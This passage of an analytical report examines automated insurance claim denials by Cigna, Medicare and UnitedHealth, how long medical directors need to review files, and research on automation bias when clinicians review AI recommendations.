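It is unclear whether Cigna considered patients like van Terheyden when it wrote its policy. Much of the guidance summarized in the 2024 version concerns routine screening. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that assesses preventive care, found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening adults without signs or symptoms of deficiency. In 2024 the Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, suggested against routine testing of healthy adults and rated the certainty of its evidence as very low. This guidance is a reasonable basis for refusing to pay for screening, but it has little bearing on a man with bone pain, whom Cigna's rule also excludes if he has no listed diagnosis.

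Other insurers use different criteria. Anthem accepts signs or symptoms of deficiency as a reason for testing. AmeriHealth Caritas Louisiana's *Vitamin D screening* does too, if the claim also has a diagnosis code from Medicare's list. North Dakota's Blue Cross plan requires symptoms plus either a diagnosed bone abnormality or an unexplained result in another blood test, such as calcium. The policy at OHSU (2026) is about as strict as Cigna's.

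These differences don't refute the defence, since medical necessity depends partly on the plan's terms and insurers may set different terms. But they weaken the idea that the policy simply records what doctors know. Part of the decision is how much care to pay for, and doctors have no special authority on that.

In the introduction to its 2026 policy, Cigna says that each request "should be reviewed on its own merits" and that medical directors have discretion in individual cases. It then says that where coverage does not depend on specific circumstances, it will deny any claim without a listed code. For vitamin D testing, the two statements are compatible only if circumstances don't matter, but a previous deficiency and a suspected excess are both circumstances of a particular patient.

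The written criteria and the code list also conflict. The 2026 criteria cover everyone over 64, but the table of accepted diagnoses marks "All other codes" as not covered. A healthy 70-year-old meets the criteria but may have no diagnosis on the list. Software could solve this by checking the patient's date of birth. If it checked only whether the diagnosis matched the procedure, it would deny a test that the policy covers.

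### What a diagnosis code leaves out

Even a reviewer who follows the written policy exactly may need facts that aren't in the codes. Suppose two 50-year-olds with bone pain get vitamin D tests, and both claims have the same code for pain, which isn't on Cigna's list. One patient was diagnosed with and treated for a vitamin D deficiency at another practice six years ago, while the other had never been tested before. Under the policy, the first patient's test is medically necessary and the second patient's is not. PxDx would mark both claims for denial, and a director who saw only the claims couldn't find the difference, even with hours to review them.

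The argument that matching is mechanical has a serious problem. Matching a code to a list is mechanical, but the policy is about patients, and the code describes a patient only roughly. Cigna could reply that the practice should have chosen a better code and can still resubmit. Resubmitting may work if someone at the practice notices, but it leaves the practice to do the part of the review that the director's signature implies is already done.

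Codes can also cause errors in the patient's favor. Cigna covers testing for people who take drugs that affect vitamin D, such as antiseizure medicines, so its list includes a code for long-term drug therapy. Because the code doesn't identify the drug, patients taking an unrelated one can also match. Since Cigna pays these claims without review, it evidently accepts some wrong payments to keep the system cheap, and it may accept some wrong denials for the same reason.

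MetroPlus' *Vitamin D Assay Testing* (2023), a New York plan's policy, is more cautious. It warns that a listed code "does not assure coverage", because the service must also be necessary in the specific case. A listed code is therefore necessary but not sufficient for payment. Requiring one makes sense only if the list includes every good reason for the test. Insurers keep revising their lists, which suggests that a complete list is hard to write. Cigna listed muscle pain and unspecified bone disorders in 2018 but had dropped both by 2026.

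The diagnosis code on a claim may not be the one the doctor first chose. CPL told its customers that when a vitamin D test lacked an accepted code, it would "pursue an appropriate Diagnosis Code" or else bill the patient or clinic. The replacement code may be accurate, but the biller looked for it to get the claim paid.

More can be at stake in prior authorization, where a denial may prevent the treatment. In *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, Humpherys and Jones (2026) calculate how much risk a single diagnosis can leave out. They imagine a patient with chest discomfort whose doctor wants a CT scan of the blood vessels. Acid reflux is the most likely of five possible causes. They multiply the probability of each cause by the risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days for patients who have it, then add the results to get the patient's overall risk.

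| Possible cause | Probability | 30-day risk if this is the cause | Contribution to overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux | 52% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Muscle or joint pain | 18% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 18% | 15% | 2.70% |
| Pulmonary embolism | 8% | 10% | 0.80% |
| Aortic dissection | 4% | 50% | 2.00% |
| Total | 100% | | 5.57% |

If the request has only the code for reflux, an automated rule will assign the patient a risk of 0.1% instead of the real 5.57%. An insurer that covers the scan when the risk is at least 2% would deny the request based on the code but approve it based on the full list. A code for unspecified chest pain would at least not suggest that the cause is harmless, but it wouldn't convey the real risk either.

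Two patients can have the same most likely diagnosis, held with the same confidence, but face very different risks. In another of Humpherys and Jones's examples, that diagnosis has a probability of 70% and a risk of 1% for both patients. The remaining 30% belongs to a condition with a 2% risk for one patient and a 90% risk for the other, so their overall risks are 1.3% and 27.7%, even though their claims could have identical codes.

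These numbers are hypothetical, so they illustrate how large the error could be, not how large it usually is. Real prior authorization requests often include clinical notes, and the danger arises when the software or the reviewer reads only the code. For a vitamin D test that the patient has already had, the same kind of omission leads to an unpaid bill rather than a missed aortic dissection.

Humpherys and Jones propose a better rule, which would calculate risk from all the likely diagnoses and compare it with a threshold set in advance. They consider a decision made this way individualized, and they don't conclude that a person must decide each case. If they are right, a computer could make an individual determination in well under a second, and neither speed nor the use of a rule would be wrong in itself.

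But the calculation needs reliable probabilities, which a claim form doesn't contain. It also assumes that once the cause is known, nothing else about the patient affects the risk. Humpherys and Jones acknowledge that when this assumption fails, the calculation can do worse than a well-chosen single label. A frail patient with kidney disease may not face the average risk for a pulmonary embolism, and someone has to notice that.

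### When a rule can settle one patient's case

A rule written for a group can fairly settle an individual's case when nothing in that person's history could change the answer. CMS gives the example of a bill for 10,000 blood cultures for one patient on one day. This is obviously a typing error, and no medical record could justify paying it. A doctor's signature would add nothing to the denial, so a review lasting 1.2 seconds would be enough.

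An insurer could try to make vitamin D testing equally simple by excluding it for everyone without a listed diagnosis. It would still have denied van Terheyden's claim, but it would be enforcing a coverage limit and would not need to tell him that a doctor had found his test unnecessary.

Medicare is Cigna's best precedent, and the comparison is stronger than ProPublica's article suggests. ProPublica objects that Medicare's automatic denials aren't medical ones. That is true of the coding edits, but Medicare has other automatic checks. CMS requires its contractors' systems to be able to compare diagnoses with procedures, and gives the example of vitamin B12 injections for pernicious anemia. Some of these checks deny claims without any human involvement. Medicare's local policies also list diagnoses that support a vitamin D test, and Mako Medical's *Vitamin D Assay Testing* (2025) reproduces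 the list for Kentucky and Ohio.

CMS requires automatic denials to rest on "clear policy", meaning a law, regulation or formal Medicare coverage determination that specifies when a service is never covered or always wrongly billed. When such a policy applies, a contractor can deny the claim even if the provider attached medical records. If a claim merely fails one criterion in a screening tool, the contractor has to make an individual determination.

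CMS also has auditors read patients' medical records to check whether particular vitamin D tests at hospitals met Medicare's requirements. The listing for these audits, CMS's *0143-Vitamin D Assay Testing* (2025), classes them as "complex", the former name for a review of medical records (CMS, 2017). Medicare contractors may still deny some of these tests automatically before payment.

Medicare also discloses which decisions involve a clinician. CMS calls a denial by software an automated review, and no doctor signs it. CMS uses a separate category, "non-medical record review", when a person looks only at the information on the claim. This is close to what Cigna's lawyers say the company's medical directors do. CMS says such a review does not require clinical judgement and restricts it to a few situations, such as when a provider never sent the records the contractor had requested.

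Medicare is a fair precedent for denying some claims by rule, but not for presenting the result as a doctor's decision about the patient. If judgement exercised in advance satisfies a requirement for a doctor's signature, the doctor who signs might never have read the policy or the patient's record.

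## How much a reviewer can take in within seconds or minutes

A medical director has to read about a patient to judge their case, and people read at a fairly predictable speed. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300.

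Much of the limit on reading speed comes from the eyes, which stop four or five times a second along a line. At each stop, a reader sees only seven or eight letters clearly. People can go faster by taking in less. In older estimates that Brysbaert reviews, people skim for the main ideas at 450 words a minute and scan for a particular word at 650, though Brysbaert accepts only scanning as a separate way of reading. Nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without losing much of the meaning.

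### A time budget for one file

A medical director reading 238 words a minute can read about five words in 1.2 seconds, Cigna's average time for a PxDx denial, and about 950 words in the four minutes that Cigna recorded for a prior authorization request. A ten-page file with 400 words per page would take about 17 minutes at that speed, and most adults would take between 13 and 23 minutes. The former Cigna doctor described signing 50 denials in ten seconds, which is 0.2 seconds each, about as long as the eyes pause on one spot while reading.

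These figures assume that the director reads every word once and understands it the first time. They leave no time to open the file, look up the policy, think or write a reason for the decision. Medical notes are also full of abbreviations and test results, which may be slower to read than ordinary prose. But an experienced reviewer will skip pages that obviously don't matter.

Ten pages is also an assumption, but even a short file can take four minutes to read. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) compared language models' drafts of the letters doctors send to justify a treatment. Letters by OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 372 words, and those by Anthropic's Claude were 64% longer, or about 610 words. Reading one takes 1.5 to 2.5 minutes, which leaves a director time for roughly a page of the medical record. The paper estimates that the treating doctor, who already knows the patient,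 would need 5 to 10 minutes to check and finish such a draft.

### How long doctors spend in a patient's record

Four minutes looks less extreme beside ordinary medical practice. In *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, 17 outpatient clinicians spent an average of 3 minutes 22 seconds per visit reviewing the patient's record. According to *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties*, US physicians average 1.1 hours of record review for every eight hours of scheduled appointments, or just under three minutes per appointment if each lasts 20 minutes. Doctors' own estimates are somewhat higher. About six in ten of the 302 doctors surveyed in *Physicians' Use of Electronic Health Record Data Elements and Decision Support Tools* said they spent 3 to 10 minutes in the record before a visit.

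But many of these doctors have met the patient before, and they can ask about anything the record leaves out. A medical director usually has only the file, so doctors reading about a stranger are a better comparison. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025), seven British general practitioners wrote realistic records of ten consultations each for invented patients, then timed themselves reading one another's records. The median reading time was about seven minutes, and times ranged from less than a minute and a half to 20 minutes. The doctors were co-authors of the study and knew they would have to write a summary afterwards, so they may have read more carefully than usual.

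Complicated cases take much longer. Emén, Torsvik and colleagues (2026), in *Physicians' use of a digital tool with information views*, gave 29 doctors the records of three real patients, which ran from 997 to 3,050 pages. The doctors spent an average of 24 minutes 20 seconds on each patient, including the time to write a summary and a care plan, even though a physician had already prepared summaries and timelines for them. At 400 words a page, reading even the shortest record in full would have taken about 28 hours. The doctors instead chose what to read, opening about eight of the original notes per patient.

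### Shortcuts through a long file

A nurse can do much of that choosing for a medical director. If the nurse reduces a ten-page file to a good 300-word summary, the director can read it in a little over a minute. A director with four minutes would then have time to read a page and a half of the original. If the nurse instead highlights a tenth of the file, the director can read all the highlights in under two minutes. Software can also do the highlighting. According to UnitedHealthcare's internal tests, a tool of this kind saved six to ten minutes per review.

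A narrow question also helps. Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, asked eight physicians to answer the same 19 questions about each of several heart failure patients. Using the ordinary hospital record, the physicians took an average of 10.3 minutes per patient, or about half a minute per question, and got about one in eight answers wrong. At that pace, a director could check one criterion in 30 seconds and eight criteria in four minutes. The physicians sped up with practice, from 12.5 minutes on their first patient to 8.6 on their last. A director who handles one type of request all day would probably speed up with practice too.

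Checking a denial properly tends to take longer than confirming that a patient meets a criterion, because denials often depend on something missing from the record. In Nick van Terheyden's case, Cigna wrote that his records did not show an earlier deficiency. Similarly, a policy might cover an operation only after six weeks of physical therapy. If page 3 of the file describes the therapy, the director can stop looking. If no page mentions it, the director has to go through all ten pages to be sure, which takes over six minutes even at scanning speed. A word search would be faster, but Shemtob and colleagues warn that clinicians can miss relevant entries that way.

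### Checking summaries written by AI

These shortcuts work only if the summary or highlighting includes what matters. Software now writes some of the summaries, and the time saved so far is modest. When Verma and colleagues gave their physicians an AI summary alongside the record, the average time fell from 10.3 minutes to 9.45, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy hardly changed. Physicians who relied on the summary for more of their answers finished sooner. At the outpatient practices, time spent reviewing records fell by 18 seconds per visit after AI summaries were introduced, but there was no comparison group.

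Checking a summary against its source takes longer than reading the summary. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, had three clinicians compare AI summaries with the conversations or hospital notes behind them, mark important content that was missing, and edit the summaries. Without help from software, the clinicians took 11.4 minutes per review, or 8.4 seconds for each sentence in the source. They found only 50.4% of the omissions and removed or rewrote 47% of the statements that the source did not support. At their pace, a medical director could check about 29 source sentences in four minutes.

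The study is small, and the clinicians were among its authors. One clinician found 70% of the omissions and another only 20%. GPT-5 decided which omissions counted, so the clinicians may have passed over some that they reasonably considered unimportant. The summaries came from Llama 3.3, an older model, and newer models may leave out less.

Omissions still occur, though. In *OmitEHR* (2026), software searched 25 AI-written hospital summaries and listed the ten most likely omissions in each. Two clinicians reviewed the lists independently, and both confirmed at least one clinically meaningful omission in 24 of the 25 summaries. Omissions are harder to spot than false statements because the summary contains no statement to compare with the record. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI note-taking, also describes this difficulty.

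Summaries can also contain serious false statements. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, found summaries that reported a negative examination as positive and an abnormal pelvic scan as normal. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, clinicians had to correct errors in 40% of cases and found the summary not thorough enough in 45%. A director who reads only the summary may be unable to detect such mistakes, even with plenty of time.

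Summaries written by people also omit important information. Shemtob and colleagues had doctors compare summaries by GPT-4 and by doctors without knowing who had written them. GPT-4 was less likely than a doctor to omit important information, although the doctors' summaries scored slightly higher overall. A nurse's summary may therefore need checking as much as a computer's.

Highlighting can make the check more thorough without making it faster. Bedi and colleagues also tested software that marks passages the summary has probably left out. When clinicians used it, they or the software identified 79% of the omissions, but the average review still took 11.3 minutes. In long hospital records, the software had to highlight more than 60% of the sentences to meet its accuracy target, so a reviewer would still have to read most of the record.

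### What radiologists can see in half a second

The best evidence that an expert can judge a case almost instantly comes from experiments with medical images. *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* describes an early one, in which Kundel and Nodine showed experienced radiologists chest X-rays for a fifth of a second. The radiologists noticed more than 70% of the abnormalities.

Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) ran a larger test with mammograms (breast X-rays) in *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer*. Twenty-three specialists saw 200 images for half a second each, in random order. A blank breast outline then replaced the image, and the specialist had unlimited time to rate how abnormal the image had looked, from 0 to 100. Given one image with cancer and one normal image, the median specialist would rate the cancer image higher about 81% of the time, compared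 with 50% for guessing. The best specialist reached 92% and the weakest 65%.

The specialists even did slightly better than chance, with a median of about 56%, on earlier mammograms of women who later developed cancer, taken before any sign of it was visible. Something about the overall texture of the tissue seems to give experts a clue. Untrained viewers can't pick it up, according to Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*.

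These results show that a very fast response can reflect real expertise, so a one-second review isn't necessarily worthless. But a glimpse is much less accurate than a proper look. A score called d′ ("d-prime") measures how well a viewer tells abnormal images from normal ones, with 0 meaning guessing. Raat and colleagues cite scores for chest X-rays of 1.0 after a fifth of a second and 2.5 with free viewing. For a radiologist equally prone to false alarms and misses, those scores mean being right about 69% and 89% of the time. For mammograms, the score rises from about 1 to 1.9, or from about 69% to 83% correct.

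Extra time helps only if the viewer uses it to search. Raat and colleagues showed mammograms to two groups of radiologists. One group saw each image for half a second. The other could look for as long as they liked but was told to give a first impression and not to search for abnormalities. The second group did no better overall. Likewise, a director who has four minutes but never opens the notes gains little from the extra time.

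In an experiment by Evans and colleagues, described in *Finding cancer in mammograms*, radiologists could tell after half a second that an image was probably abnormal, but they did no better than chance when they tried to mark the spot on a blank outline. Radiologists' first impressions are also not very consistent. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists rated the same images on two occasions. Only 13 matched their own earlier ratings closely enough to meet the study's minimum standard, and agreement between radiologists was poor.

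A written record is much harder to judge at a glance than a mammogram. A radiologist can take in a mammogram's overall pattern at once, but a reader has to work through a page a few letters at a time. The page for a patient who completed six weeks of therapy looks almost the same as the page for one who never started, and the next page may change the meaning of either. A denial also has to give a specific reason, but a glimpse produces only a vague sense that something is wrong.

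Practice also affects how much a reviewer can take in quickly. The radiologists in Raat and colleagues' study had each read at least 2,000 mammograms in the previous year, and radiologists can often learn later whether a patient had cancer. Debby Day said Cigna's medical directors got no such feedback from appeals. A director who gets no feedback can become faster and more confident without becoming more accurate.

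In coverage review, the closest equivalent to a glimpse is probably noticing at once that two familiar codes don't match, which only repeats the software's check.

### When experts read faster than usual

A small experiment in radiology suggests that experts miss more when they are asked to hurry. Five radiologists each read 12 abdominal and pelvic CT scans at their normal speed and 12 others of similar difficulty at twice that speed. Major misses rose from 6 in 60 scans to 16 in 60, and four of the five radiologists did worse at the higher speed.

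Studies of ordinary work give a less consistent picture. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a comparison of scans that radiologists had misread with similar scans they had read correctly. The misread CT scans had taken an average of 25.8 minutes, and the correctly read ones 25.0 minutes. For ordinary X-rays, the averages were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes. The comparison included only 27 CT scans and 30 X-rays, so it could have missed a real difference. It does show that radiologists routinely interpret some images in about a minute.

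*Computed tomographic colonography* covers a much larger sample of 4,862 bowel scans. Radiologists who spent longer on scans they judged normal found slightly more polyps, with a 16% increase in time associated with a 1% increase in the detection rate. In neuroradiology, heavy workloads seem to matter more than the time spent on each scan. Radiology Business reports that error rates at one US hospital system were more than three times as high in shifts with 67 to 90 studies as in shifts with 19 or fewer. Another analysis linked neuroradiology errors to busy shifts but also to longer reading times, presumably because difficult scans take longer and are easier to misread.

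The two kinds of evidence are compatible. Radiologists who set their own pace can spend less time on easy scans and more on hard ones, so their reading times are a poor guide to their accuracy. In the experiment, radiologists had to read every scan at double speed, which left less time for the hard ones. A productivity target for medical directors would probably do less harm if they could use time saved on easy cases for hard ones than if the target were so tight that they had no time to spare.

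### What fits into the time

The table below roughly estimates what a reviewer can do in different amounts of time. The estimates are for a reviewer who reads at average speed, is not interrupted and already knows the policy.

| Time | Words read | What a reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 4 | Notice that two familiar codes don't match |
| 30 seconds | 120 | Read a very short summary, or check one fact in a marked passage |
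| 4 minutes | 950 | Read the doctor's letter and about a page of notes, or check several set criteria in a well-organized file |
| 20 minutes | 4,760 | Read a ten-page file once, with about three minutes left to decide and write a reason |

A reviewer can't read a sentence about the patient in one second, so that isn't enough time for an individual determination. Thirty seconds can be enough when the decision depends on one fact and someone has already found the page that states it.

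An average of four minutes is harder to assess, because directors can save time on simple requests and spend it on harder ones, though they don't have much to save. If one file in five needs a full 17-minute reading, a director averaging four minutes has only 45 seconds for each of the other four, enough to read about 180 words.

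## Confirming a recommendation compared with deciding afresh

A medical director who starts with only the file has to keep reading until they have enough to support a decision. Often, though, a nurse or a program has already recommended one, and confirming it takes much less work. Under the policy that requires six weeks of physical therapy before an operation, a director deciding afresh has to look for the therapy in the file before deciding. If the file is already marked "deny, no therapy on record", the director may look only if something raises a doubt.

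Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. People may act on a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because the software didn't flag it. Anchoring is a broader effect in which the first information a person receives influences their later judgement too much. It can affect people who do check, because they start from the suggested answer and don't move far enough from it.

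Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe a common way to measure how far advice moves people:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

A doctor who estimates 20%, sees a computer's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. Moving towards good advice is sensible, so a high weight is a problem only when the advice is poor. A coverage decision often has no halfway point. A director with some doubts about a proposed denial either reverses it or signs it, and the signature does not show those doubts.

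### What clinicians do with wrong advice

In mid-2025, researchers in Pakistan gave 44 physicians six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes, with optional advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

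Because only half the cases had flawed advice, the loss on those cases was probably about twice the average, or 23 points. But no group worked without AI, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the effect of not having good advice.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) could separate these effects in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* because their 46 physicians first answered each dermatology question alone. The physicians then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA, with the passages it cited, and could change their minds. In 48 cases the physician had been right and CORA was wrong. The physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of these cases (65%) and gave it up in the other 17.

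When physicians judged that none of the passages CORA cited supported its wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases, compared with 8 of 23 when they thought at least one passage did. The numbers are small, and the questions with convincing citations may have been harder. Still, these physicians had committed themselves to an answer before seeing CORA's, whereas a medical director who sees the recommendation first has no earlier answer to defend.

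A run of good advice can also make people less careful. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80% to 20%. A medical director may similarly have confirmed thousands of sound denials before seeing a bad one.

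Doctors can make the same mistake as software without seeing its suggestion. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who saw a wrong suggestion made the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 cases. When the researchers hid the suggestion, doctors made the same mistake in 19 of 47. The difference could be due to chance, and much of the agreement would evidently have happened anyway, because some cases mislead both doctors and software. A nurse and a medical director who apply the same policy could also make the same mistake independently.

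### Deciding against the clock

To test the effect of time pressure, Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 people who work in pathology, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later the participants repeated the task, this time shown estimates from a real AI model that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

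The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for a type of DNA test. In 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%, a participant who had been right alone ended up wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Earlier studies in other specialties found rates of 6% to 11%. The 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right, so the rate must be higher among those in which it could mislead someone. But some participants might have changed their estimates after two weeks even without seeing an AI estimate.

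Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, with 19 under the countdown and 19 without it. But the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without. Participants had less time to form their own view, so they relied more on the AI's figure. Its weight in a statistical model of all the estimates rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under time pressure.

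Ten seconds is still about eight times Cigna's average time for a PxDx denial. It is realistic for estimating cells in an image, which pathologists often do by eye, but not for reading a medical record.

Extra time doesn't reliably protect people from bad advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants took longer over decisions when more was at stake, but if anything they deferred to wrong AI advice more often. A director with four minutes to review a denial can look for evidence against it or reread the reasons for it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in emergency medicine, discusses an experiment in which people under time pressure decided faster, and about as accurately, when the advice came before their own judgement. That is a good reason for an employer to show the recommendation first, as long as the recommendations are usually right.

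### When people and software do better together

AI advice often improves doctors' decisions despite these errors. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images. After receiving AI support, they corrected 384 initial errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to incorrect ones.

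Seeing the AI's answer first does not always do harm. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 US physicians to see an AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Those who saw it first scored 85% and those who saw it second scored 82%, but the difference could be due to chance. Both groups did better than physicians with conventional resources, who scored 75%. However, the physicians spent more than ten minutes on each case, and the researchers encouraged them to challenge the AI.

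These results compare doctors who have AI advice with doctors who don't. The case for requiring human review depends instead on how software whose output a doctor checks compares with software alone, and doctors do less well in that comparison. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI alone scored 87% or 90% (the paper gives both figures), at least as high as either group of physicians using it. Chanda and colleagues' counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of 736 cases, or 87.5%. The physicians, who chose which of its answers to accept, scored 82.6%, lower than if they had accepted them all.

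Doctors can also reject good advice. In the ear study, clinicians who disagreed with the AI and kept their own view were right only 32% of the time. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners looking for disease in the esophagus disregarded correct suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases.

In insurance review, how many wrong denials the doctor catches matters most to patients, so average accuracy isn't the right test. A doctor who reviews only proposed denials can turn a denial into an approval but not the reverse. Overriding a correct denial may make the insurer pay for unnecessary care, but it can't deny anyone treatment. The nearest equivalent in Chanda and colleagues' study is the 31 of 48 cases in which physicians kept a correct answer when CORA was wrong.

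Some doctors seem barely affected by AI advice in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no consistent difference between the clinical notes of doctors who had received AI-written assessments and those of doctors who had not. The doctors may have used their own judgement or paid little attention to the assessments.

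### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

Many laws assume that a person can catch an algorithm's mistakes. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight. Green uses the term to mean a person's judgement when the algorithm produces a result, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a risk score. Green concludes that most of the evidence shows people can't provide this oversight reliably, and that the policies rarely cite evidence that they can.

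Green also argues that these policies can do harm by making a faulty algorithm look acceptable. An agency can adopt a tool without showing that it works, because a person is supposed to correct it. When the tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved the result. Green proposes that an agency be required to justify using the algorithm, show evidence that any human checks work, and get public approval before starting. The proposal doesn't call for removing people from decisions.

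Green wrote about governments but notes that much of the analysis applies elsewhere, and it fits insurers well. The industry's pledge of clinician review is meant to reassure patients, but it includes no measure of how many wrong denials the clinicians catch.

The newer experiments partly counter Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms reliably. Chanda and colleagues' physicians resisted wrong advice about two-thirds of the time, so they were not simply deferring. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier research, reports that experts and more self-confident people are less likely to follow wrong advice. Performance also depends on how the advice is presented. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, physicians scored 7.6 points higher when they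 saw information about the AI's reliability, including a traffic-light rating for each case. But Chanda and colleagues' physicians still lost about a third of their correct answers to bad advice, which is consistent with Green's claim.

One could also defend human review as a weak check that is better than nothing. A doctor who catches 5 wrong denials in 100 has still helped five patients. Whether this answers Green depends on what would replace the requirement. If insurers would otherwise have to prove that their tools are accurate, they may be able to use the doctor's signature to avoid a better safeguard. If software would otherwise deny claims alone, removing the doctor would leave patients worse off. It is sensible to keep the doctor but not to treat the signature as evidence that the tool is safe.

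Another defence is that some decisions need a person because they depend on individual circumstances. Green accepts this, but it supports giving the case to someone who examines those circumstances, not having someone sign off without examining them.

The evidence from medicine may even be too favorable to insurers, because treating doctors have more reason to notice a bad tool. *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025) examines 31 US legal cases and reported harms. In all 11 legal cases about clinical decisions, the tool was used by someone other than the treating doctor, usually an insurer or a state government. Tools that doctors used and found faulty were mostly withdrawn after complaints, while private companies often kept theirs until patients sued. The sample is small and counts some lawsuits twice, but the difference is plausible because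 treating doctors often see what happens to the patient and medical directors usually don't.

Reviewers may not learn that a recommendation was wrong even when they see the results. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) found that physicians struggled to learn from feedback that contradicted an AI's classification of fictitious patients.

### How nH Predict is used

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long Medicare Advantage members will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation, often after hospitalization. The dispute over the tool is about whether its forecast can shape a coverage decision that a doctor formally makes.

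In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed in the Lokken lawsuit over the use of nH Predict, UnitedHealth Group says the tool draws on past experience with similar patients. It estimates a patient's length of stay, how much function they will regain, how intensive their therapy will be, how much help they will need afterwards and how likely they are to return to hospital. It also shows where similar patients went next. UnitedHealth says it has given the patients' lawyers documents that explain the tool's inputs. But in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota did not require the company to hand over the underlying data, rules or source code, which will make it harder to test how the tool weighs those inputs.

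A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, follows each patient's stay. UnitedHealth says the coordinator uses the forecast to plan for discharge and to help set the date of the next coverage review. On that date, the coordinator collects records from the facility, then either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director. Coordinators can't deny coverage. UnitedHealth says only medical directors do, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on nH Predict.

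Even if all of this is true, the forecast can still affect who receives a denial by influencing when a stay is reviewed. Suppose two patients both need 20 days of care. The tool forecasts 14 days for one and 21 for the other, and the coordinator schedules their reviews to match. Only the first patient faces a possible denial while still needing care. A reviewer who carefully judges that patient's condition afresh on day 14 would extend the stay, and the early review would then do no harm.

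The coordinator knows the forecast, though, and may find it hard to ignore. Rosbach and colleagues found that even poor AI estimates influenced pathologists, although less strongly. UnitedHealth has stated that medical directors don't rely on nH Predict, but they may still see its forecasts. A director who never sees the forecast can't anchor on it, but still receives a case that a coordinator has declined to approve.

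naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and the equivalent of 122 full-time medical directors, or roughly 16 coordinators per director. If each coordinator referred one case a day, a director would have about half an hour for each in an eight-hour day. At four referrals a day, that would fall to less than eight minutes. These rates are only illustrations, but they show that the directors' time depends heavily on how many cases coordinators approve.

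The patients' lawyers also asked for the metrics naviHealth used to evaluate employees, including any for length of stay, to learn how closely managers held staff to the forecasts. UnitedHealth objected that metrics for coordinators were irrelevant because they don't issue denials. It offered to show that directors' pay did not depend on the number or percentage of requests they approved or denied. In March 2026 the court ordered it to produce performance records for coordinators as well.

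The court was right to see these as relevant, because a coordinator evaluated on keeping stays close to the forecast would have a reason to refer patients whose stays ran longer to the director, even if nobody rewarded the director for denying coverage. The order did not decide whether naviHealth used such a target or whether nH Predict determined coverage.

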